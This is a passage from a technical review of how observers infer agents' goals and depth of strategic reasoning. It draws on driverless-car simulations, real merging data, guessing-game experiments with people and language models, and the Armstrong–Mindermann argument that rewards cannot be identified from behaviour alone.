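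In 500 test encounters per method, the collision rate when the left-turning car arrived first was 0.0 per cent with the image and 1.57 per cent with the track alone. Both versions planned for the whole posterior. The difference is probably two or three collisions, so it is weak evidence of greater safety. The image had a clearer benefit when the other car went straight. The car using it steered much less, because it didn't need to prepare for a turn. The colour code was more reliable than a real indicator, which drivers sometimes forget to use.

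A second test used a weaker clue. Four fifths of the other vehicles were cars, half of which turned left, and the rest were trucks, which never did. Without an image, the probability of a left turn is 40 per cent. Seeing a truck reduces it to zero, while seeing a car raises it only to 50 per cent. The image mostly helped with trucks, because the observer knew at once that they would go straight and no longer swerved to give them room. For left-turning cars, the collision rates were 0.58 per cent with the image and 1.73 per cent without, which match one and three collisions in 173 encounters.

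### A car stuck behind a slower one

At the intersection, the observer can learn the other driver's goal just by waiting for the turn. Waiting may not help on a single-lane road. Liu and colleagues simulated a driverless car with another car behind it, whose driver had to slow down to avoid a collision. The observer had to infer that driver's preferred speed from 15 steps of both cars' speeds. Preferred speeds clustered around 6 and 14 m/s.

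When the rear car's preferred speed was lower than the front car's speed, the rear car drove at its preferred speed, and the posterior was narrow and correct. When its preferred speed was higher, it had to follow at the front car's speed. Every preferred speed above the front car's speed leads to the same behaviour, so the likelihood is flat over that range. The posterior was therefore wide, with two peaks, and stayed close to the prior.

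The observer still learns a lower limit on a stuck driver's preferred speed. Suppose drivers always travel at their preferred speed when free to, and the observer measures speeds exactly. If the car in front does 4 m/s, nearly all drivers would be stuck behind it, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior. At 6 m/s, half of the slower group would have dropped back, so the probability that a stuck driver belongs to the slower group falls from a half to a third. At 10 m/s, the driver almost certainly belongs to the faster group, but the observer can only use the prior to estimate how much faster than 10 m/s the driver wants to go.

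Liu and colleagues' observer only watches, but since it is in the car in front, it could find out more by speeding up. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) develops a planner for this kind of probing. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot similarly steers a person towards places where their next move will reveal their goal.

### A different mix of drivers

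The networks learned their prior from the same simulator that supplied the test encounters, with the same mix of goals. At a real intersection, the share of drivers who turn left may be quite different. Suppose a car's early motion is three times as likely when it is about to turn left as when it is not. Networks trained on an even mix should then give a left turn a probability of 75 per cent. The correct figure is 25 per cent if one driver in ten turns left at that intersection, and 96 per cent if nine in ten do.

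The driverless car becomes too cautious if it overestimates how often drivers turn left, but underestimating this can be dangerous. With the costs used earlier, a car whose networks had learned that only 2 per cent of drivers turn left would expect going first to cost 2 and yielding to cost 5. Without further evidence, it would go first, even at an intersection where half the drivers turn left.

If the observer knows the local mix of left-turning and straight-on drivers, it can correct for this. If one driver in ten turns left, it would multiply the weight of each left-turn sample by 0.1/0.5 and that of each straight-on sample by 0.9/0.5, which changes the estimated probability of a left turn from 75 per cent to the correct 25 per cent. *PriorGuide* (2025) develops a more general way to adapt a trained estimator to a new prior. Such corrections depend on the original posterior being accurate.

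The method may be inaccurate for behaviour unlike its training data. Liu (2023), in *On Game-Theoretic Planning with Unknown Opponents' Objectives*, tested an early single-car version on cars that kept a constant speed, so that their preferred speed was obvious. The fastest speed in the training data was about 18 m/s, and for cars that drove faster, the networks often gave a narrow posterior around the wrong speed. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of networks trained to produce posteriors. When real data differ from the simulations used in training, a network's posterior can be wrong even for the assumed model, and its stated uncertainty is then unreliable. A method that computes each posterior afresh still gives the right one for the assumed model, if it runs properly.

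### Real drivers

The simulated drivers' behaviour before the turn may also have revealed less about their goals than real drivers' behaviour does. *Human Driver Behavior Prediction based on UrbanFlow* (2019) reports that an earlier neural network predicted whether drivers would turn left, turn right or go straight from up to 150 m before an intersection, with an average accuracy of over 85 per cent. The likelihood may therefore be less flat in real traffic, in which case maximum likelihood would perform better than it did here.

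Some evidence from real intersections supports using games to model drivers. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, fitted a game to the tracks of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. The game predicted vehicles left out of the fitting better than a version in which drivers ignore each other's responses. For vehicles that had others to interact with, the average position error was 7.62 m instead of 8.09 m, about 6 per cent lower. But they gave the model each vehicle's route, which the observer in the driverless car has to infer.

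They also found that the tracks usually don't determine how much weight a driver puts on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic, because the recorded vehicles mostly stayed so far apart that this part of the cost hardly mattered. In simulations of tighter encounters, raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share that ended in a collision from 43 to 12 per cent. Liu and colleagues' observer knows the corresponding weight, the 400 in the cost above, and infers only the goal. With real drivers, it could infer the goal correctly and still misjudge how much room the other driver will leave.

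The simulated driver knows the driverless car's true objective, so the assumption behind level-1 inference holds by construction. The driver also computes its moves from a game in which the driverless car knows the driver's goal. A left-turning driver therefore expects the driverless car to make way, even though the car may still think the driver is going straight. This probably made the encounters more dangerous than they would be with a driver who allowed for being misunderstood.

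A more cautious driver would create a different problem for the observer. According to *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning* (2023), left-turning drivers who go first tend to start turning early, while those who yield keep straight for longer. A driver who wants to turn left but wrongly expects the driverless car to go first will therefore look for a while like one going straight on. Networks trained only on drivers who know the driverless car's objective have no examples of this mistake in their training data, so they could treat the delay as evidence against a left turn.

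## Guessing games: measuring depth of reasoning when payoffs are known

An observer who is wrong about how far agents reason will infer the wrong objectives. To measure how far people reason, experimenters fix participants' objectives by paying them according to known rules, which leaves only the depth of reasoning to infer.

The best-known experiment of this kind is "guess two-thirds of the average". Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If depth-0 players choose at random, their guesses average 50. A depth-1 player expects this average and guesses two-thirds of it, which is 33.3. A depth-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2. If the fraction is $p$, a depth-$k$ player guesses $50p^k$. When $p$ is two-thirds, guesses shrink towards 0 as depth increases, and the only Nash equilibrium is for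 everyone to guess 0.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this experiment with groups of 15 to 18 people, using fractions of one-half, two-thirds and four-thirds. In the first round, nobody in the one-half and two-thirds groups guessed 0. Almost half of their guesses were close to the predictions for depth 1 or depth 2, and at most a tenth were at depth 3 or beyond. Many of the rest fell between the predicted values or above them.

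The best guess in the two-thirds groups would have been about 25, which is close to the depth-2 guess. Someone who could work out the equilibrium, but rightly expected the others not to, would look like a depth-2 player. A low guess shows how deeply a person expects others to reason, and that person may be able to reason more deeply.

### What depth 0 does

All these numbers depend on the starting point of 50. The same guess of 22.2 implies a different depth if depth 0 does something else:

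| Assumed depth-0 guess | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth implied by 22.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 2 |
| 100 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 29.6 | 19.8 | Between 3 and 4 |
| 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 1 |

A starting point of 33.3 might suit people who have heard how earlier groups guessed.

Nagel also tested 100 instead of 50 as the starting point. Guesses in the one-half groups couldn't distinguish the two, because starting from 100 only adds one to everybody's depth. For example, a guess of 25 is depth 1 from 50 and depth 2 from 100. In the four-thirds groups, four-thirds of 100 is above the limit, so players starting from 100 would guess 100 at every depth. This can't explain why guesses clustered at lower numbers. As in the two-target game, changing a known part of the game resolved an ambiguity that more data from the same game would not have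 resolved.

In games without an obvious midpoint, the choice of starting point can matter even more. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, call it a free parameter of the model. We can picture their example as an investor deciding whether to enter a venture with a better-informed partner. Conditions are good with probability 3/4. Only the partner knows whether they are good, and the partner joins only if they are. Entering earns the investor 1 if the partner joins. If the partner stays out, entering earns −1 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones, an average of −2.

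Suppose a depth-0 partner ignores the conditions and joins with probability $q$. Entering is then worth $q - 2(1-q) = 3q - 2$ to a depth-1 investor, who enters if $q$ is above 2/3 and stays out if the partner tosses a coin. A depth-2 investor realises that the partner stays out only when conditions are bad, which makes entering worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5 = −0.5, so this investor stays out whatever depth 0 does. An observer who sees the investor enter could infer depth 1 if they allow $q$ to be above 2/3, but an observer who assumes that depth 0 tosses a coin would find no depth above 0 that fits.

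### Sixteen games instead of one

Even with the right starting point, a single guess can have several explanations. In the two-thirds game, a player might rule out guesses above 66.7, since two-thirds of the average can't be higher. If the player then assumes that others choose at random between 0 and 66.7, the expected average is 33.3 and the best guess is 22.2. A player reasoning to depth 2 would also guess 22.2, but for different reasons.

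Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed 16 games to separate such explanations. Each of two players has a target, such as 0.7 or 1.5, and earns more the closer their guess is to that target times the other player's guess. Each player also has a lower and an upper limit, and the computer moves any guess outside this range to the nearer limit.

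Suppose a player has a target of 1.5 and limits of 100 and 900, while the partner has a target of 0.7 and limits of 300 and 500. At depth 1, the player expects the partner to guess 400 on average, and guesses 600. At depth 2, the player expects the partner to guess 350, which is 0.7 times the player's midpoint of 500, and guesses 525. At depth 3, the player guesses 630, and the equilibrium guess is 750. If the player's target falls from 1.5 to 1.3, the depth-1 guess falls only to 520, but the equilibrium guess falls to 390.

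The 88 people in the main part of the experiment played all 16 games, with changing partners and no feedback. Forty-three of them made exactly the guess that one of the candidate rules predicts in at least seven games: 20 matched depth 1, 12 depth 2, 3 depth 3 and 8 the equilibrium. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 whole-number guesses, so this could hardly happen by chance. Because the predictions also assume that people maximise their own payment, exact matches are good evidence that spite, generosity or confusion did not cause these departures from equilibrium, which is hard to show when the payoffs are unknown.

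Most of the players had to click on boxes to see the targets and limits, so Costa-Gomes and Crawford could also record what those players looked up. A depth-1 player needs only their own target and the partner's limits, while a depth-2 player also needs the partner's target and their own limits. Using guesses and searches together, the researchers could reliably classify 55 of the 88 people, or 63 per cent: 29 were at depth 1, 14 at depth 2 and 1 at depth 3, while 10 played the equilibrium and 1 anticipated how people really play. The other 33 remained unclassified, even with known payoffs and 16 carefully chosen games.

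In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers trained people to play against a computer that followed a known rule. When the computer played the equilibrium, most of the people who had passed a test could find the equilibrium guesses. This supports the view that low depth of reasoning often reflects what people expect of others, although the researchers had dismissed those who failed the test.

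### A different action for every depth

Write $a^{(k)}$ for the action of a depth-$k$ player. Zhang and Sarkar's requirement for distinguishing depths up to $K$ is then

$$a^{(j)} \neq a^{(k)} \quad \text{whenever} \quad 0 \le j < k \le K.$$

Bargaining over a fixed pool fails this test because the claims alternate with depth. If a player at depth 0 claims seven of ten coins, so do players at all other even depths.

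The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The two-thirds game satisfies it, but other ways of reasoning lead to the same guesses, and the predictions for depths 9 and 10 are only 0.4 apart.

Language models are harder to test, because they may have read about the famous games in training or may just continue a pattern. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built a new game, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and earns that amount. A player earns an extra 10 for picking exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's number, and an extra 3 for picking exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's number.

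A depth-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. Depth-1, depth-2 and depth-3 players pick 17, 14 and 11. A depth-4 player jumps to 18, which earns 18 + 3 = 21, because subtracting 3 again would give 8, which earns only 8 + 10 = 18. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. A depth-10 player picks 20 again, so the game can distinguish depths only up to 9.

Four language models played this game and adapted versions of three older games. When the prompt stated the opponents' depth, DeepSeek v4 Pro chose correctly in 87 per cent of ring game trials, Qwen 3.6 in 86 per cent, Gemma 4 in 71 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41 per cent. Sonnet was nearly always within one step of the correct depth, and its written reasoning usually contained correct best responses but stopped too early.

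Sonnet's shortfall may reflect the wording of the prompt more than a limit on its reasoning. The prompt described opponents' thinking in words up to depth 3. From depth 4 it gave a number, such as "Level 5", and this is where Sonnet began to fall a step short. Sonnet may have played as a Level 5 player instead of against one. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from that of greater depth.

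In another version, the models had to work out the opponent's depth from 30 past moves, which the researchers generated with random noise. Even with the least noisy records, accuracy was 55 to 66 per cent in the ring game, 10 to 18 per cent in an auction where both bidders pay their bids, and below 3 per cent in a game about dividing 20 points.

These last two results probably understate the models' ability, because the scoring ignores the noise. In the division game, both players get what they demand if the demands add up to 20 or less. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80 per cent of its value and the higher one earns nothing. A depth-5 opponent should demand 15, and the reply scored as correct is 14. But with the researchers' noise, this opponent demands less than 15 about half the time, so a demand of 14 earns about 5.5 on average, while a demand of 12 earns about 8.4. A model that made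 the best use of the record would demand 12 and fail the test, and an observer who overlooked the noise would conclude that it was reasoning at depth 8.

In the auction, by the same calculation, the best bid is usually one above the "correct" one. The models' accuracy there rises to between 78 and 90 per cent if a choice one step away also counts as correct.

### Beliefs and choices

Gill and Rosokha use students' reported expectations as well as their choices. The students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and picked one of ten strategies for each, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. A depth-2 student expects others to use strategies that do well against opponents who pick at random.

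To count as a given depth, a student had to report beliefs close to those for that depth and choose a strategy close to a best response to the reported beliefs. "Close" allowed a loss of about 11 or 12 per cent of the achievable payoff. Gill and Rosokha chose this tolerance because it gave the largest number of students exactly one depth. The results were as follows:

| Depth that fits the student's beliefs and choice | First game | Last game |
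|---|---|---|
| Only depth 1 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Only depth 2 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both depth 1 and depth 2 | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even with both kinds of data, only 35 per cent of students had a unique depth in the first game and 40 per cent in the last.

Most students acted more or less on their beliefs. In the first game, about half chose a strategy that would earn at least 95 per cent of the best possible payoff if their beliefs were correct. This doesn't show that separate analyses of beliefs and choices would give the same depth, because this method mainly uses the reported beliefs to decide between depth 1 and depth 2, and the choice only has to fit those beliefs. Gill and Rosokha cite more direct evidence from an experiment by Danz, Fehr and Kübler, who estimated each person's depth once from beliefs and once from choices. The two estimates were highly consistent.

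Choices at the same depth varied greatly with the payoffs. Under a broader classification that assigns the "both" group to one depth or the other, 84 per cent of depth-2 students chose always to defect in the first game when cooperation paid little. When it paid well, none chose a strategy that began by defecting. Knowing someone's depth could therefore help an observer infer unknown payoffs.

### Whether depth carries over

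An observer can use a depth measured in one game to infer a player's objectives in another only if the player's depth stays the same. There is some evidence that it does. The 20 people whom Costa-Gomes and Crawford matched to depth 1 made exactly the depth-1 guess 68 per cent of the time across all 16 games. However, the researchers chose these people because their guesses were consistent, and the games all had the same format.

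Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tested a much wider range of games. They started with fewer than 200 human choices from a game in which players request an amount and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. They used these choices to find a mix of instructions, each describing a different depth of reasoning, that would make the language model GPT-4o choose as people did. They then used the same mix to predict how 4,500 people would play 1,500 new games. With these instructions, GPT-4o gave people's actual choices about 1.5 times as much probability, on average, as it did without them.

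This suggests that the mix of depths in a population carries over between games to some extent. It can't show that individuals keep the same depth, because each person played only one game. The instructed model also beat a standard cognitive hierarchy model by nearly as much, so some of its success probably came from what GPT-4o had already learned about how people behave.

Other evidence suggests that an individual's depth of reasoning can change between games. Gill and Rosokha cite work by Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann that divides people into "stayers", whose beliefs imply the same depth in different games, and "movers", whose beliefs do not. The stayers had depth-1 beliefs, while the movers tended to have deeper ones. Zhang and Sarkar cite research by Georganas, Healy and Weber in which depth varied with the structure of the game and the incentives.

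Depth also seems to depend partly on practice and partly on the person. Among Gill and Rosokha's students with a unique depth, the probability of being at depth 2 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game than in the first, and 9 points higher for each additional standard deviation in score on a test of abstract reasoning.

Nagel concluded that depth of reasoning did not increase over four rounds, because the most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at 2. But the most common depth can stay the same while many people move up to it, and in her two-thirds groups the share of guesses at depth 2 or more rose from 51 per cent in the second round to 81 per cent in the fourth.

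A language model's measured depth depends heavily on the set-up. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, tested six older models on 15 games and found that each model's depth hardly changed with the opponent. However, GPT-4o's average depth fell from 1.10 to 0.60 when it could first discuss the game with another copy of itself, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.66 to 1.46 when it could see all earlier rounds. The choice of theory also mattered, since Llama 3.1 had the highest average depth of the six under a level-k model, at 1.13, but only the third highest under a cognitive hierarchy, at 0.75.

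The models' depth of reasoning may have stayed steady across opponents only because they had too little information about those opponents to adapt. The models that Zhang and Sarkar tested did change their depth when the prompt described the opponent's depth. People who respond to what they expect of others should also adjust, so a depth measured against strangers in a laboratory may not apply when they face a colleague or a rival.

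An observer who takes an agent's depth from an earlier guessing game can badly misjudge its objective if that depth has since changed. In the two-target game, agent 1's choice of 1.5 implied a target of 0 at depth 2 but −3 at depth 1. The observer should therefore treat the earlier depth estimate as a prior and infer depth and objective together from the new behaviour.

The observer also has to decide what depth 0 means in the new game. The estimate of −3 depends on the assumption that a depth-0 agent picks its own target, so that agent 1 expected agent 2 to pick 6. If depth-0 agents picked 3 instead, a depth-1 agent that chose 1.5 would have a target of 2 × 1.5 − 3 = 0, the same target as the depth-2 agent. So an observer who knew agent 1's depth could still get its target wrong by 3.

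## Merging traffic: inferring reward and depth of reasoning together

An observer who knows neither what drivers want nor how far they reason has to infer both from the same behaviour. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) developed an early method for this in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* and tried it on recordings of real merges. In each merge, one car has to move into a lane that another car occupies. Each driver's reward is a weighted sum of progress (speed, and how much of the lane change is complete), comfort (how hard the car accelerates or brakes) and safety (distance from the other car, up to a limit). The observer knows these features and infers the weights $\theta$.

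A depth-0 driver treats the other car as a stationary object and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A depth-1 driver expects the other driver to behave this way and make no room, so tends to wait. A depth-2 driver expects the other to wait, so is more inclined to go.

The same three researchers had earlier defined depth 0 differently. In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020), a depth-0 agent is a follower who accommodates the other's next move, which makes depth-1 agents aggressive and depth-2 agents cautious. An observer who sees a driver push in would probably infer depth 1 under this definition and depth 2 under the later one.

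### How the method alternates between depth and reward

The method starts with a guess at the weights and repeats these steps:

1. For the current weights, the program computes each driver's noisy policy at every depth. It works upwards from depth 0, so at each depth it only has to plan for one driver against a known opponent.
2. It goes through each recorded merge and updates the probability that each driver has each depth.
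3. It adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more likely, averaging over the depths by their current probabilities.

The noisy policy in step 1 is the logit formula, applied to the total future reward that a driver expects from each action. Step 2 uses Bayes' rule. If driver $i$ takes action $a^i_t$ in state $s_t$, the new probability of depth $k$ is

$$P(k \mid \xi_t, \theta) = \frac{\pi^{i,k}_\theta(s_t, a^i_t)\; P(k \mid \xi_{t-1}, \theta)}{\sum_{k'} \pi^{i,k'}_\theta(s_t, a^i_t)\; P(k' \mid \xi_{t-1}, \theta)},$$

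where $\xi_t$ is the record up to step $t$ and $\pi^{i,k}_\theta$ is the driver's policy at depth $k$. All depths start out equally likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that going first is worth 1 to a merging driver, minus a penalty $c$ if the other car keeps coming. Waiting is worth 0, and the precision is 1. A depth-1 driver is sure the other car will keep coming, so going is worth $1 - c$. A depth-2 driver thinks the other car will make room with probability 0.9, so going is worth $1 - 0.1c$ on average.

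If $c$ is 5, the depth-1 driver goes 2 per cent of the time and the depth-2 driver 62 per cent, so seeing a driver go raises the probability of depth 2 from 50 to 97 per cent. If $c$ is 0.5, the drivers go 62 and 72 per cent of the time, and the probability rises only to 54 per cent. The evidence an action gives about depth therefore depends on the weights, so the observer can't infer the depths first and the weights afterwards.

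Step 3 maximises

$$\sum_{\xi} \sum_{k} P(k \mid \xi, \theta)\, \log P(\xi \mid k, \theta),$$

where $k$ now stands for both drivers' depths. This is an approximation to the log-likelihood. It is higher than the log-likelihood by an amount that grows as the depths become more certain, so the method slightly favours weights that make drivers' depths look clear-cut. With two candidate depths, this bonus is at most log 2, or 0.69, per driver in each merge.

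The method learns one set of weights for all the merging drivers and another for all the drivers already in the lane, while depth of reasoning can differ from merge to merge. Pooling the drivers gives the observer more data on each weight. But if one merging driver pushes in because he cares less about safety than the others, the model can fit this only as greater depth or chance. The inferred depths may therefore partly measure differences in what drivers want.

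### Tests on simulated agents

Tian and colleagues first used simulated agents in a two-car merge and in Pac-Man, a maze game in which a ghost hunts a player who collects dots. They generated 30 interactions in each, with agents that reasoned at various depths. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones, and the data were almost as likely under the learned weights as under the true ones.

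They describe the comparison with other methods on these data as mainly a sanity check, because the simulated agents reasoned exactly as their method assumes. The correlations are also not a very demanding test, since each agent had only three weights.

The 2020 paper contains a harder test of the same kind, with 25 weights per agent and depths of up to 2. From 100 simulated encounters, the method identified the depth correctly 86 per cent of the time for one agent and 92 per cent for the other. This shows that an observer can separate reward from depth using such data, provided the observer knows what depth 0 does and the agents reason in this way.

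### Thirty real merges to learn from and fifteen to test

The real merges took place at a site in China and come from INTERACTION, a public collection of traffic recordings. Tian and colleagues learned the weights from 30 merges and used them to regenerate another 15. They compared their method with two alternatives. One assumes every driver is at depth 1. The other assigns leader and follower roles in advance and learns each driver's weights as if that driver had known the other's path.

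| Assumed reasoning | Average distance from real paths | Yield decisions reproduced | Merging driver's main concerns | Other driver's main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth inferred for each driver | 10.86 | 0.93 | Progress, comfort and safety | Progress and comfort |
| Everyone at depth 1 | 17.38 | 0.73 | Safety and comfort | Safety and comfort |
| Fixed leader and follower | 24.02 | 0.60 | Safety and comfort | Safety or progress, depending on the run |

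One test merge, chosen for its complexity, illustrates the differences. Both drivers accelerated at first. The merging driver then eased off, saw the other slow down, and accelerated into the lane. The method with inferred depths reproduced this sequence. With both drivers set to depth 1, each tried to yield to the other until the end of the lane forced the merging driver to go. With fixed roles, each accommodated the other's recorded path, and the merging driver gave way, unlike the real one.

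The last two columns of the table matter most for inferring objectives. The recordings and features were the same in every row, but the driver with right of way appears to care mainly about progress and comfort in the first row and about safety and comfort in the second. In the third row, the weights for this driver fell into two separate groups over 15 runs from random starting points. Someone who ran the method only once would have found one of these answers and had no reason to suspect the other.

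### How strong the evidence is

The yield decisions correspond to about 14 correct merges out of 15 for the new method, 11 for the depth-1 method and 9 for the method with fixed roles. All the methods faced the same merges, so the comparison depends on the few where they disagreed. In the best case for the new method, it disagreed with the depth-1 method in three merges and was right in all three. If the two were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the new method one time in eight. Against the method with fixed roles, the best case is five disagreements, which would all favour the new method one time in 32. The path distances also favour the new method, but Tian and colleagues report only averages, without their spread or unit. If the distances are in metres, even the best method was typically off by more than two car lengths.

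They also don't explain how they set each driver's depth in the test merges. If they inferred it from the test recordings, the method with inferred depths had some information about the outcome that the depth-1 method could not use.

The real drivers' rewards are unknown, so the researchers could check only whether the inferred weights were plausible. They argue that drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to others, which fits the first row of the table. But a driver who cares a lot about safety and is confident that the merging car will wait would behave in much the same way.

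None of the alternatives in the table is an equilibrium method, although Tian and colleagues present their work partly as an improvement on such methods. Researchers still use equilibrium to learn rewards from traffic. In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Song (2026) assumed a quantal response equilibrium and learned drivers' payoffs from recordings of German motorways to predict cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a tight gap and makes the car behind brake. The best models were right over 75 per cent of the time overall. Up to 51 per cent of the cut-ins they predicted took place, compared with 4.4 per cent for an earlier equilibrium model that took its payoffs from a physics-based formula. This suggests that learning the payoffs can help a great deal even without inferring depth, but it doesn't show which account of reasoning is better.

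Some independent evidence counts against fixed roles. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured when drivers changed speed in six collections of recordings. In 59 per cent of the 225 merges they extracted from INTERACTION, the two drivers' changes came within 0.4 seconds of each other, and in 37 per cent one driver clearly changed speed first. A model in which one driver always leads therefore seems a poor description of many merges. Li and colleagues warn, however, that timing doesn't reveal drivers' objectives or how they make decisions. About 64 per cent of the responses they detected came within 0.4 seconds, so the half-second steps in the earlier study were probably often too coarse to show who was reacting to whom.

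### What later methods changed

A depth-2 driver has to know a depth-1 driver's weights to predict that driver's move. Tian and colleagues assume that drivers know each other's weights. The other level-1 methods that Khan and colleagues criticise rely on the same assumption.

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, dropped this assumption for teams whose members may never have met. Their observer starts with a list of possible reward functions, called profiles, and estimates how probable each teammate would consider each profile after watching the others act. It then infers each person's reward, given those changing beliefs. In a simulated two-player search-and-rescue task, the method worked when the list included profiles close to the teammates' real goals. But the calculation did not settle on an answer when the list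 included profiles with opposite goals, so the observer needs a fair idea beforehand of what people might want.

Tian and colleagues also assume that each driver keeps the same depth of reasoning throughout a merge. They doubt this assumption because drivers in the recordings sometimes seemed to try to out-think each other at the start.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let depth vary from moment to moment. Their "depth" is how many steps ahead one person plans, so it doesn't measure reasoning about other people. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their method predicted people's next action correctly 65 per cent of the time on the crossing and 72 per cent on the motorway, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method that assumes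 unlimited foresight.

Other researchers use depth of reasoning to plan a car's moves without inferring anyone's reward. *CHARMS* (2025) starts with a preset depth-0 driving strategy and computes the higher depths from it, while *ReWAM* (2026) learns each depth's responses from expert drivers. *ReWAM* is designed to avoid computing an equilibrium, which would take too long while driving.

A planner can also allow for its model of the driver being wrong. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a robot car infers whether a human driver is leading or following, and how well either role explains the driver's behaviour. If neither role fits, the robot car guards against everything the other car could physically do. This protects the robot car when its model predicts badly, but not when the model has the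 wrong reward and still predicts well.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate reward from reasoning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this last problem is a general one. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which stands for the person's whole way of reasoning, including mistakes. The planner turns a reward into behaviour, $p(R)$. Suppose an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and call this behaviour $\pi$. Every pair for which

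$$p(R) = \pi$$

explains it perfectly.

Every possible reward belongs to some such pair, because a planner $p$ could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Even complete knowledge of the person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward unless the observer assumes something about the planner. Whatever someone does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the behaviour would make their loss at least half the largest loss possible.

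When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. One explanation is that the driver wants nothing and acts purely from habit. Another is that he gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he does, and never looks beyond the next action. Both are absurd, but they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any explanation has to contain. A realistic explanation would also have to specify how each of the driver's biases works and how strong it is, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and call it a conjecture.

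Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If the planner $p$ and reward $R$ explain the behaviour, so do the reward $-R$ and a planner that treats every reward as $p$ would treat its negative. The second pair is about as simple as the first. For example, a driver who wants to avoid collisions and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to collide and always chooses the worst action for that goal.

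Tian and colleagues exclude such explanations by allowing only noisy reasoning at a few depths, starting from a fixed depth 0. The restriction is reasonable, but success on the test merges can't confirm it, because the opposite reward paired with the opposite planner would reproduce those merges equally well.

### Assumptions, other data and varied settings

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring rewards is hopeless. They point out that people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about what counts as a sensible aim or a reasonable way to pursue it, and an observer could adopt the same assumptions.

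An observer might also assume less about how a person plans and learn more of it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method, apparently the one in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the person's systematic mistakes. This still requires assuming that the person's real planner is close to noisily rational.

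An observer who correctly assumes that a person is biased can learn more from their behaviour than from a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone can move towards one of two rewards but may fall into a hole on the way. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist learns which one they prefer.

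However, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very small errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Relying on the merging weights is therefore risky, because real drivers are unlikely to follow the depth model exactly. They also find that most models of behaviour are not robust to a wrong discount factor, and the merging method assumes that the discount factor is known.

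Data other than behaviour can help an observer choose between explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call. She may want to win and think from the cards that she will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. These rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could inspect it to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. If she were human, the observer would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

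A more practical option is to ask drivers what they expected the other car to do, much as Gill and Rosokha asked students about other players. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) combines traffic recordings with experiments in which people drive and give their own evaluations. Kim and colleagues found that their measures of inferred foresight correlated with questionnaire scores for anxiety and impulsivity. This is some evidence that the measures reflect a real trait, though it doesn't test the inferred rewards. The observer also has to assume that people report honestly and understand their own reasoning.

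Watching people in more settings need not narrow down their rewards if the observer doesn't know how they reason. Varied settings removed the ambiguity in the two-target game because the observer already knew how the agents reasoned, but Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, including one that produces the observed habit in each setting. Paying people to change their behaviour doesn't avoid the problem either. If a driver waits more often when paid to wait, the observer learns about his reasoning only by assuming that he wants the money.

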